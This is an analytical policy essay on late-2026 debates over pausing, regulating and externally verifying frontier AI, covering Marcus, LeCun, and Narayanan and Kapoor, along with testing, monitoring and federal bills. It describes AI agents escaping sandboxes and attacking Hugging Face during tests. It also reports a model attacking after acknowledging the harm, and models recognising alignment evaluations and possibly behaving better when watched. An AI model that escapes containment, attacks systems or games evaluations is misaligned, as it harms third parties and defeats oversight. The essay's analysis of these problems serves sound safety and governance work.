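Marcus's argument about survival is reasonable for a single epidemic or a regional war, but weaker for a system that acts everywhere at once. It also doesn't show that the survivors would still be in charge. Coxon told New York's city council on 5 October that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Someone who accepts Marcus's reasons for doubting extinction could still agree that loss of control is more likely than not. A case for strict rules doesn't depend on extinction either, since a catastrophe that killed 1 percent of people would kill about 80 million.

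A boycott appeals to Marcus because it needs no legislation, and he has lost faith in the US government. When he testified in 2023, the senators seemed to want to act, but he says nothing substantial has come to a vote. By 2024 he was already urging the public to fight back. In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), he complained that AI companies expect citizens to absorb the damage from their products "without them paying a nickel". He still wants laws too. In the autumn he told PBS News that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he also thought the White House's safety framework insufficient.

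A boycott might not slow research at first. If customers left, Northfield could use the idle chips to train Heron's successor. Larsen and Dean propose the opposite, moving computing power out of research and into serving customers. Research would slow later, when Northfield had less money for new chips, unless investors covered the loss.

### Building, deploying or connecting

Marcus wants to "pause building (or at least deploying)" AI that people cannot trust, and to stop giving it access to the internet. Pausing building would have different effects from pausing deployment. If Northfield stopped building, hospitals could keep using Heron with all its faults. Stopping deployment would make patients safer, but Northfield could continue working on Heron's successor.

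His reasons mostly support the second demand, as they did in 2023. He says that machines are too unreliable, not too smart, and that people are giving them too much power to affect the world.

That position has a gap, because a ban on selling new models would not have stopped the attacks of summer 2026, which happened during tests. The demand about the internet, however, would have covered the UK institute's tests and, if it extended to indirect connections, OpenAI's as well.

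Such a rule would also block work that customers increasingly pay for. Heron could still summarise a record that a doctor gave it, but it couldn't look up a drug's latest safety warning or book an appointment online. Banning access would therefore effectively stop many products from being deployed.

### What deterministic AI would guarantee

Marcus would like the field of AI to return to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, or at least to make determinism its central aim. He points out that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website or broken out of a sandbox, whereas LLM-based systems are often spectacularly right but sometimes bafflingly wrong.

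Determinism in the literal sense would help less than he suggests. An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random. Developers can remove most of that randomness by always picking the most likely piece. Heron would then give the same answer each time a doctor asked the same question, but if that answer contained an invented dose, it would be wrong every time. A doctor who reworded the question might still get a different answer.

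Marcus wants something stronger, a system that follows instructions reliably. A simple route planner comes close because people wrote its rules. Its designers can prove that it finds the shortest route on any map, although the map may be out of date. But a route planner is also safe because it can only suggest roads, not run code or write to strangers. Marcus's comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the safety comes from deterministic rules and how much from narrow powers. Even a system that follows instructions reliably can do harm, as in Norbert Wiener's example of a bottle factory that follows its program exactly and bankrupts its owner.

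Deterministic rules can also limit what an LLM does. Suppose a shop lets Heron approve refunds, but a conventional program pays them. The program checks that the order exists, that it has not already been refunded, and that the refund is no larger than the price. If the program is correct and Heron cannot alter it, no mistake by Heron can cost the shop more than the price of the order. Heron can still approve bad claims, because the program can't check whether the customer's photograph shows a broken vase.

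This arrangement resembles the hybrid systems that Marcus recommended in 2018. It is more practical than starting again, because nobody has built a purely rule-based system with anything like an LLM's range. But it gives a guarantee only where someone can write down in advance what must not happen, which is easy for refunds but hard for medical advice.

### Whether Marcus's condition could be met

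The pause would last until developers can ensure that AI is reliable and trustworthy. If that means AI never makes serious mistakes, the condition will never be met, because people don't meet it either. If it means that mistakes are rare enough for a given job, whether AI meets the condition varies enormously from job to job.

Suppose an organisation gives Heron 100,000 tasks a year and will accept an average loss of €100,000 a year from its mistakes. The numbers are invented.

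| Heron's job | Damage from one failure | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters that a clerk checks | €10 | 1 in 10 |
| Paying known suppliers | €1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Running code with open internet access | €10 million | 1 in 10 million |

Current models may already be good enough for the first job. For the third job, Northfield would need to run about 30 million tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that Heron met the standard. A thousand copies, each doing one task a minute, could finish the tests in three weeks. But the result would mean little if the tests differed from real work or if Heron detected that they were tests.

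This is the best argument for Marcus's interest in deterministic methods. When the acceptable failure rate is too low to test, engineers need some other reason for confidence, such as a proof that the system cannot take a certain action. An easier solution is to reduce the damage a failure can do. If Heron had no internet access and a failure cost only €1,000, the acceptable rate would rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 without any improvement in the model.

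A pause on deployment could therefore be lifted one job at a time, as systems became good enough for each. A pause on building is harder to lift, because nobody can show that a new design is reliable until somebody has built it. Such a pause would need an exemption for prototypes, or it could turn into the permanent ban that Marcus says he sees no reason for.

Marcus wants to pause "incorrigible AI", which he defines as AI that we cannot trust or align to human values, so passing a reliability test would not be enough to end the pause. He also wants better political answers before it ends, including a deal with China, but he does not say who would decide whether they were good enough.

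### LeCun's case against slowing down

LeCun's technical doubts overlap with Marcus's. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Hoffmann, Marcus said that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns". LeCun thinks they are good at predictable sequences, such as code and mathematics, but that most real-world events are much less predictable. According to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that robots still cannot do what a ten-year-old can, and that no fully autonomous car exists, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

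Unlike Marcus, who concludes that such systems are too unreliable to release, LeCun concludes that they are too limited to be very dangerous. He called an AI takeover science fiction in the same week that executives were still giving speeches and interviews about why AI should slow down. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives his reasons. He said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated. He also said that progress happens gradually in many fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and rule humanity, and that developers can fine-tune LLMs so that they don't give dangerous answers.

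The exception for mathematics and software is large, because an agent needs software skill to break out of a sandbox or attack another company's servers. An AI could do a great deal of damage through a network even if it couldn't do physical tasks such as folding laundry.

Gradual progress can also have sudden effects. Suppose a model must get 20 steps in a row right to escape, and each new model is somewhat better at every step. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 80 to 90, 95 and then 99 percent, the chance of escaping rises from about 1 percent to 12, 36 and 82 percent. Anyone watching only for successful escapes would see almost none from the first model and frequent ones from the fourth. It would be better to measure the separate steps, and LeCun's argument is much stronger if companies do that and act on the results.

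Fine-tuning may explain why Anthropic's later models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the UK institute's simulations. But training a chatbot to refuse a dangerous question is easier than training an agent to stop when it is stuck on a task. Neither kind of training is secure in the openly published models that LeCun favours.

LeCun has changed his explanation of why AI companies issue warnings. In 2023 he accused their leaders of exaggerating the danger to capture regulators. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that he now calls Dario Amodei "deluded" and describes talk of extinction as the worst marketing campaign imaginable. He blames effective altruism, a movement long concerned with AI risk, for "paranoia" inside the companies. His charge has shifted from insincerity to delusion, but neither would show that the warnings are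 false. LeCun also has an interest in the dispute, since he founded AMI Labs to develop an alternative to LLMs.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley and the French research institute Inria, is nearly as impatient with the alarm. According to Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he told Libération that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that such talk becomes very harmful when it dominates public debate. He thinks many of the worried young people at AI companies are naive and have never built real products under proper discipline. That may describe some of them, but not Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, or Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun.

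### The oversight LeCun accepts

LeCun said in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, as long as people set proper safety standards. 박 quotes the remark but doesn't say who would set the standards, or whether companies would have to meet them before training, testing or selling a model.

If LeCun meant the comparison with airliners literally, it would commit him to a lot of regulation. A manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell an airliner, and the regulator examines the design and the way the factory works as well as the finished plane. An equivalent system for AI would resemble the review before release that Marcus proposed to the Senate, and would also cover part of the development process. LeCun may have meant only that competent engineers would follow good standards voluntarily.

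The Seoul remark is compatible with the product rules and common standards he accepted in 2023. He also blames the summer's incidents on leaky sandboxes and poor human oversight, so he must at least want companies to contain and supervise their agents better. This doesn't commit him to wanting a government to require it, but his complaint that many laboratories don't understand cybersecurity is a good reason for a government to do so.

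LeCun's own technical argument also supports regulating deployment. Nam quotes him as saying that a system acting in the physical or digital world must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, because otherwise nobody can ensure it acts safely. LeCun thinks LLMs cannot do this reliably, yet companies already let them run code, send messages and spend money. If he is right, regulators have a reason to restrict such agents now, whatever happens to AI research.

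Prediction alone would not make LeCun's proposed systems safe either. When researchers asked, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, and then attacked. LeCun could fairly reply that stating an action's consequences is different from using a prediction to choose an action. But a machine that plans with good predictions still needs a way to rank the outcomes, and if it ranked them badly, its good predictions would make it better at causing harm.

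### Narayanan and Kapoor on extraordinary measures

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026, before the summer's attacks, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them that AI was changing the economy slowly but thought its risks were abnormal enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products.

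The doubters concede that their argument about slow adoption does not cover misuse. A hospital needs years to reorganise its work around a new tool, but a criminal can use the tool the same day. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

They treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree, with three marks. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm, especially where a less restrictive alternative exists. It is also more extraordinary if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks a measure has, the better its justification must be. Here is how the test might apply to some measures:

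| Measure | Acts before the harm is shown | Burdens people not responsible | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order against publishing any model's weights | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| Law that pauses the building of all untrustworthy AI | For the worst harms | Yes, including careful developers | No |
| Law that requires secure sandboxes for agents under test | No, since July 2026 | Mostly no | No |

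The last row matters because the essay is mainly about misuse, in which a criminal does the harm and the developer only supplies the tool. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's own test caused the damage, without misuse by anyone outside the company, so a rule for such tests would apply to the party responsible. Fairly strict control of testing looks ordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard.

They don't oppose every restriction. They call American export controls on chips a modest intervention, and say that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they think nonproliferation needs a bottleneck. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, and controlling them has still taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no such bottleneck, and openly published models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

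The doubters fear that governments would respond to each failure by asking for more power, first over published model weights, then over every new release, and perhaps over where researchers may travel. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online, though the final law was narrower. The US government also restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later removed those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

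The encryption case shows that a government can mistake a defensive tool for a threat. It is less informative about AI agents, because encryption software never attacked anyone. The request for a limit is still fair, and some supporters of pacing can meet it. For example, a 60-day wait before a new model may work on its successor would not restrict what anyone may publish.

### If governments go on neglecting resilience

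The Knight First Amendment Institute essay bases its case for resilience on the history of computer security. In the early days of internet worms, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites, and attacks caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies responded by building safer browsers and operating systems, fixing flaws faster and paying people to report them, while governments did not restrict computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders have used them well because they know their own systems better than attackers do.

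Narayanan and Kapoor want the same effort for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, many of which can do little to defend themselves. Their recommendations against biological attacks include better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has done little to build resilience. That work needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and American policymaking has accumulated too many procedures and too many people who can block a decision. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because the president can do much of it alone, and more satisfying, because the burden falls on those who created the risk. Even where both sides agree, as they do on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, Narayanan and Kapoor could not point to any concrete federal action.

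They predict that if the neglect continues, policymakers will have to take extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well. A country that relies on nonproliferation alone could lose its protection all at once when somebody finds a much cheaper way to train a capable model. The harm would be worse because nobody had prepared in the years before.

This is also why a delay and better defences are worth more together. Suppose 5,000 hospitals have weak computer security, and restrictions keep a dangerous capability from criminals for four months. A public programme that secures 500 hospitals a month would protect 2,000 in that time, while a neglected one that secures 20 a month would protect 80. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the shortness of the delay is a reason to spend on resilience. The example supports them, but it also shows that a government that spends the money has more reason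 to want the delay.

The warning soon looked less hypothetical. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) counts a wave of hacking that some people called "Black October" among the harms of generative AI, along with deepfake pornography, phishing and disinformation. Jason Clinton of Anthropic expected the attacks to get much worse but thought the bad period might last only a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict roughly the same if defenders catch up, as they did with computer worms, but hospital systems could still fail in the meantime.

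### Who can make an untrustworthy system safe

None of these doubters expects a superintelligence to take over soon, and how strongly they doubt LLMs does not explain the policies they favor. Marcus and LeCun, whose views of the technology are the closest, disagree the most about a pause. They differ mainly over who can be relied on to keep an untrustworthy system from doing serious harm.

LeCun relies on the developer, who can build a better sandbox and eventually a better kind of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on many other people, from bank managers to DNA suppliers, whose defences should work even when a developer is careless. Marcus does not trust the companies or the government to act in time, so he wants the AI system itself to become trustworthy before people give it power.

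Each premise is partly a prediction about institutions, and experience could change it. If sandboxes held for several years while models became much stronger, Marcus would have less reason to want development stopped. If agents kept escaping from sandboxes that independent experts had approved, LeCun could no longer blame bad design. Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be weaker if attackers kept succeeding after governments had funded serious defences, but governments have so far done little to fund them.

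| | Marcus | LeCun | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical doubt | LLMs are unpredictably wrong, and more scale brings diminishing returns | LLMs don't understand the physical world or reliably predict the results of their actions | Capabilities may keep rising, but their effects on society depend on slow adoption and outside limits |
| Main fear | Catastrophe from unreliable AI with too much power | Public panic, and control of AI by a few companies | Attacks on poorly defended institutions, and growing state power over technology |
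| Preferred control | Review before wide release, no internet access for untrustworthy AI, and a boycott if governments don't act | Rules on products, and safety standards whose authority he leaves open | Defences across society, with transparency and audits |
| View of a pause | Wants one on building, or at least deploying, until AI is trustworthy | Opposes any slowdown | Oppose broad restrictions, but see some value in short delays that help defenders |
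| Changes since 2023 | Has lost faith in Congress and turned to the public | Now calls the companies' warnings delusion more than self-interest, and has founded a rival to LLM developers | Set out the case for resilience in 2025, and in 2026 stressed how badly government had neglected it |

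## Late 2026: outside control of AI companies and their systems

LeCun thinks developers can contain their own systems if they take security seriously. Marcus wanted outsiders to review a model before any wide release, and by late 2026 many people who build frontier models also wanted someone outside their company to check their work.

### Why companies should not be the only judges

A developer loses money by holding back a model, and its customers can't fully inspect what they buy. A hospital can try Heron on old cases, but it can't see how Northfield trained the model or how the model behaved in earlier tests. Many of the people a failure would hurt aren't customers, so they can't protect themselves by choosing another product.

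Suppose another month of testing would cost Northfield €300 million in delayed sales and remove a 2 percent chance of an accident that does €50 billion of damage. The month would prevent an expected €1 billion of damage. If Northfield had to pay only a tenth of the damage, the month would save it an expected €100 million, which is less than the €300 million it would lose. Northfield would therefore release Heron at once, even if its staff were honest and their estimates were right.

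This argument does not depend on superintelligence. It applies equally to a model that makes up drug doses, so people who disagree completely about the future of AI can accept it.

Companies sometimes hold back, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, and a bad accident would harm a company's reputation as well as its victims. But how far a company restrains itself depends on who runs it and what its rivals are doing. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of one of the bills now before Congress, says "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants companies to show that they have prepared properly before their systems go into wide use.

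Even a company that asks for regulation has an interest in how legislators write it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before the House and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

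Officials have bad incentives too, because the public will blame them for an accident they allowed but rarely for a useful product they delayed. They may also understand a model less well than its developer does. These are good reasons to give a regulator skilled staff and deadlines, and to let a court overrule it.

### What each instrument can catch

| Instrument | When it acts | What it can find or do | What it tends to miss |
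|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | After training, before customers get the model | Finds dangerous abilities and behaviour that testers know how to provoke | Harm during development, and very rare faults |
| Embedded evaluator | From research onwards | Finds risky internal use, ignored warnings and broken promises | Problems that leave no trace in the company's records |
| Incident report | After something goes wrong | Reveals patterns across companies and users | Events that the company overlooks or the law doesn't count |
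| Power to block or withdraw | At any stage the law covers | Stops a danger that somebody has found | Unknown dangers, and published weights |
| Liability | After harm, though the threat of it acts earlier | Makes carelessness expensive | Harm that nobody can trace, or that is too large for the company to pay for |

Nobody can yet say when testers have done enough tests to call a model safe. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* concedes this and concludes that governments should license private testers. Today, small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing would turn their work into an industry and attract money for better tests. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, also wants competing private verifiers, because fixed rules would soon be out of date (quoted in Capitol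 Releases). The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might be faster and more independent than an industry built from nothing.

Competition between verifiers could make them worse. If Northfield chooses and pays its own verifier, it has a reason to choose a lenient one. A regulator could avoid this by assigning verifiers to companies and charging all the companies a fee.

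Verifiers also need a standard. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, originally had them judge whether a developer had done enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Read as a comparison of expected values, this standard is very permissive. A model with expected benefits of $20 billion would pass even with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, because the expected damage is only $10 billion.

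### Inspectors inside the company

An embedded evaluator might have acted on the warning that OpenAI missed in May, when an agent reached the internet during training. Testing the finished model would not have uncovered it. An evaluator who read the security reports could have asked what the company had done about the warning, but might also have missed its importance.

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack made a short visit on terms they had agreed with OpenAI. An evaluator with a legal right to stay and to see documents would not need the company's agreement. Amodei writes that Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. Such an arrangement is a useful trial, but the company can end it if the findings become inconvenient.

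Ten evaluators at each of five companies would make only 50 people. They could not review everything that tens of thousands of agents do, so they would rely heavily on the companies' automatic monitors. One of their most useful jobs might be to test those monitors, for example by staging a harmless escape from a sandbox and seeing how long it took anyone to respond.

They would also need someone to report to. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. That is quick for a government, but still a long time for software, since OpenAI's agents did most of their damage in under a week.

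### Reports, orders and lawsuits

California and New York require a company to report a theft of model weights only if somebody gets hurt. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a June draft of the FRONTIER Act did not require actual harm but left out deception by the model. The July version also did not require harm, and it covered unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, and deception outside a designed evaluation if the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control.

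But a company can report only what it notices. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before OpenAI saw anything suspicious. Victims therefore need a way to report incidents too, and an agency has to compare their reports with the developers'.

The government has already shut down models without a law written for the purpose. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced a bill to require a reliable way to shut models down. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported such a requirement.

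The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a specific power to suspend a model's development, internal use or release if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the Secretary would need a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

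These safeguards make the power easier to accept, but they also limit it to emergencies. The bill defined a catastrophe as an incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. An official who merely suspected that Heron hid its intentions would struggle to meet that standard.

Liability does not require officials to predict anything, but its effect depends on what a victim has to prove. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators proposed a duty of care for AI companies in September. Under an ordinary duty of care, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had been careless, which is hard without an agreed standard for careful testing. Hugging Face would not have to show this if developers were liable for whatever their models did without permission. However, that rule could be unfair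 to Anthropic in a case like the UK test, where a government institute chose the conditions.

### Aircraft, medicines and banks

Supporters of outside control often say that governments already license aircraft and medicines. These comparisons are good evidence that an industry can operate under strict review, but weaker evidence that the same kind of review would work for AI.

An aircraft regulator approves a design, and the manufacturer builds many copies of it. A medicines regulator approves a substance at specific doses for specific patients. In both cases, people later use the same product that officials tested, and its makers can list most of the conditions of use. Evidence therefore accumulates, and an airline can learn a great deal about the next flight from a million safe ones.

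Northfield may change Heron every few weeks. To be 95 percent confident that Heron makes a serious mistake less than once in a million tasks, a regulator would need to see about 3 million tasks without a serious mistake. If hospitals check 100,000 of Heron's tasks a day, this would take 30 days. But if Northfield updates Heron every 14 days, hospitals can check only 1.4 million tasks for each version. Even if they find no serious mistakes, the regulator can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about one in 470,000. The regulator can combine the evidence from several versions only if it has reason to think the updates didn't change how often Heron makes serious mistakes.

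Northfield could offer hospitals a version of its model that it promised not to change for a year. The hospitals would know which version they were using, but they would wait longer for corrections and improvements. The frozen model could still be used for just as many jobs, so the approval would have to be limited to particular ones, such as summarising records.

Review can also fail for a product that does not change. US officials certified the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding how much its flight-control software could do. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The regulator had relied on Boeing for much of its information, as an AI regulator would rely on AI companies.

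Bank supervision is a closer match because it applies to the institution as well as its products. A bank makes new loans every day without an official approving each one. Instead, examiners at the largest banks read internal records, question managers and check that the bank could survive losses. A similar examiner at Northfield could follow Heron through research, internal use and release, however often it changed.

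Supervisors with access to a company may still fail to act in time. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found serious weaknesses before it collapsed in 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them fast enough. Supervisors of AI companies would also lack a measure as useful as a bank's capital, the money it has available to absorb losses, because nobody knows how to calculate how much misbehaviour a sandbox can contain.

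### Models that suspect a test

Some products behave differently during tests. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

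In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. In the institute's earlier simulations, Mythos 5 had raised that possibility in 2 percent of runs. The two figures come from different tests, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but a rate of 96 percent is a serious problem for predicting how the model will behave in use.

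For example, suppose testers run a hypothetical AI model, Heron, 500 times. It identifies 480 of the runs as likely tests and misbehaves in 5 of the 500, or 1 percent. If it always behaves well when it identifies a run as a likely test, all 5 failures came from the other 20 runs, a failure rate of 25 percent. Its failure rate with real customers would then depend on how often it identifies their requests as likely tests.

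| Share of real tasks in which Heron suspects a test | Expected rate of misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|
| 96% | 1% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 5% | About 24% |

A perfect result is also much less reassuring if few of the runs count. If Heron passed all 500 runs and every run counted, testers could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was below 0.6 percent. If only the 20 runs in which Heron did not suspect a test counted, they could be equally confident only that the rate was below about 14 percent.

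The institute's finding does not prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, in which case the 1 percent figure would be accurate. It might also suspect tests just as often in ordinary work. Testers need evidence on both points, and they can't get all of it from the model's written reasoning, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

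Tests remain useful for finding out what a model can do. If Heron breaks into a well-defended network during an exercise, it has that ability, whatever it believed about the exercise. But good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere.

Monitoring after release avoids part of the problem because it records real work. It can also find faults too rare to show up in tests. If Heron makes 100 serious mistakes a day and its users notice and report only one in a hundred, an agency that collects the reports will still receive about 30 a month.

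With monitoring, somebody has to suffer the first mistakes, so it suits small, correctable harms better than an escape or a biological attack. It also raises questions about patient privacy, and it cannot cover copies of a published model running on other people's computers. A company can reduce the harm from early mistakes by releasing Heron to a few customers at first and by monitoring its own staff's use from the first day.

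### Three federal bills

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

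| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Rule on release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Approval required first | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
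| Internal use | Emergency orders could suspend it (July version) | The approval rule concerns release | Evaluators test models before internal deployment |
| Growth of capabilities | Emergency orders could suspend development (July version) | No direct limit | The regulator can limit growth or the inputs to development |

Only the SAFE AI Act would make testing before internal use routine. The July version of FRONTIER moved partly in that direction by requiring large developers to explain their decisions about internal use in a published framework and to report catastrophic risks arising from that use. Schiff's bill is the strictest about release because a company could not treat the regulator's silence as permission. But, like any release licence, it would not have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

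The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require a certain level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

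Limits on inputs would be much easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. Suppose CAISI ruled that the best model's time horizon, as measured by METR, could at most double in a year. The top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than eight times the bottom, so a company could far exceed the limit without anyone being sure it had. CAISI can count chips more accurately, provided companies disclose how they use them. Human oversight would also need a careful definition, since a researcher who approves hundreds of an AI's experiments a day may not understand any of them.

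A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A regulator would need that information to set a sensible limit, though tracking would not itself slow development.

The weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress had passed the same law in June 2025, those measures would have taken effect in December 2026, five months after the Hugging Face attack.

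Opinion in Congress has also shifted toward letting states keep stronger AI laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state rules on auditing, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risk, although Policy Gradients notes that it generally left states free to regulate how people use AI. The September Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three later proposals would override stronger state laws. This protects the public if the federal standard is weak, but it also makes companies follow several sets of rules.

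### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The White House moved faster than Congress, mostly without new legislation. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, but this does not oblige companies to admit them. The SI Force, a White House body, has gone further and given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

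Hashim and colleagues say that Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Informal approval can work while companies want to stay on good terms with the president. A statute is more dependable because it can set a published standard, give companies a right of appeal and survive a change of government.

Six countries and ten companies signed a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

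The phrase "where appropriate" lets a signatory decide that a test isn't needed. The promise of alerts is more useful, because it takes little effort to keep and helps even if only some companies keep it. If one company warns the others that its agents have found a new way out of a widely used sandbox, they can close the hole before their own agents find it.

### Whether existing laws have changed what companies do

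California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the EU has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models since August. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere. The law leaves a lot for the state to decide during implementation, such as what counts as "extensive" use inside a company.

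Companies' published documents are weak evidence of how much such laws have changed their behaviour. Several developers had safety frameworks before California required them, so a published framework may only show that a company continued an existing practice. Better evidence would be a practice that a company adopted because of the law or dropped after a penalty.

The Commerce Department's use of export law against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is a clear case of legal power changing what a company could do. But it was an order to stop, so it is little evidence about disclosure. Other changes in 2026 had more than one possible cause. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes after its agents attacked another company, and Anthropic voluntarily invited evaluators in.

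When OpenAI paused in August, it was keeping a promise in its own safety policy. If that promise was also part of the framework that California requires OpenAI to publish, the company had a legal reason to keep it as well as a moral one. The legal reason was probably weaker, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the cost of leaving a frontier company's chips idle for two weeks.
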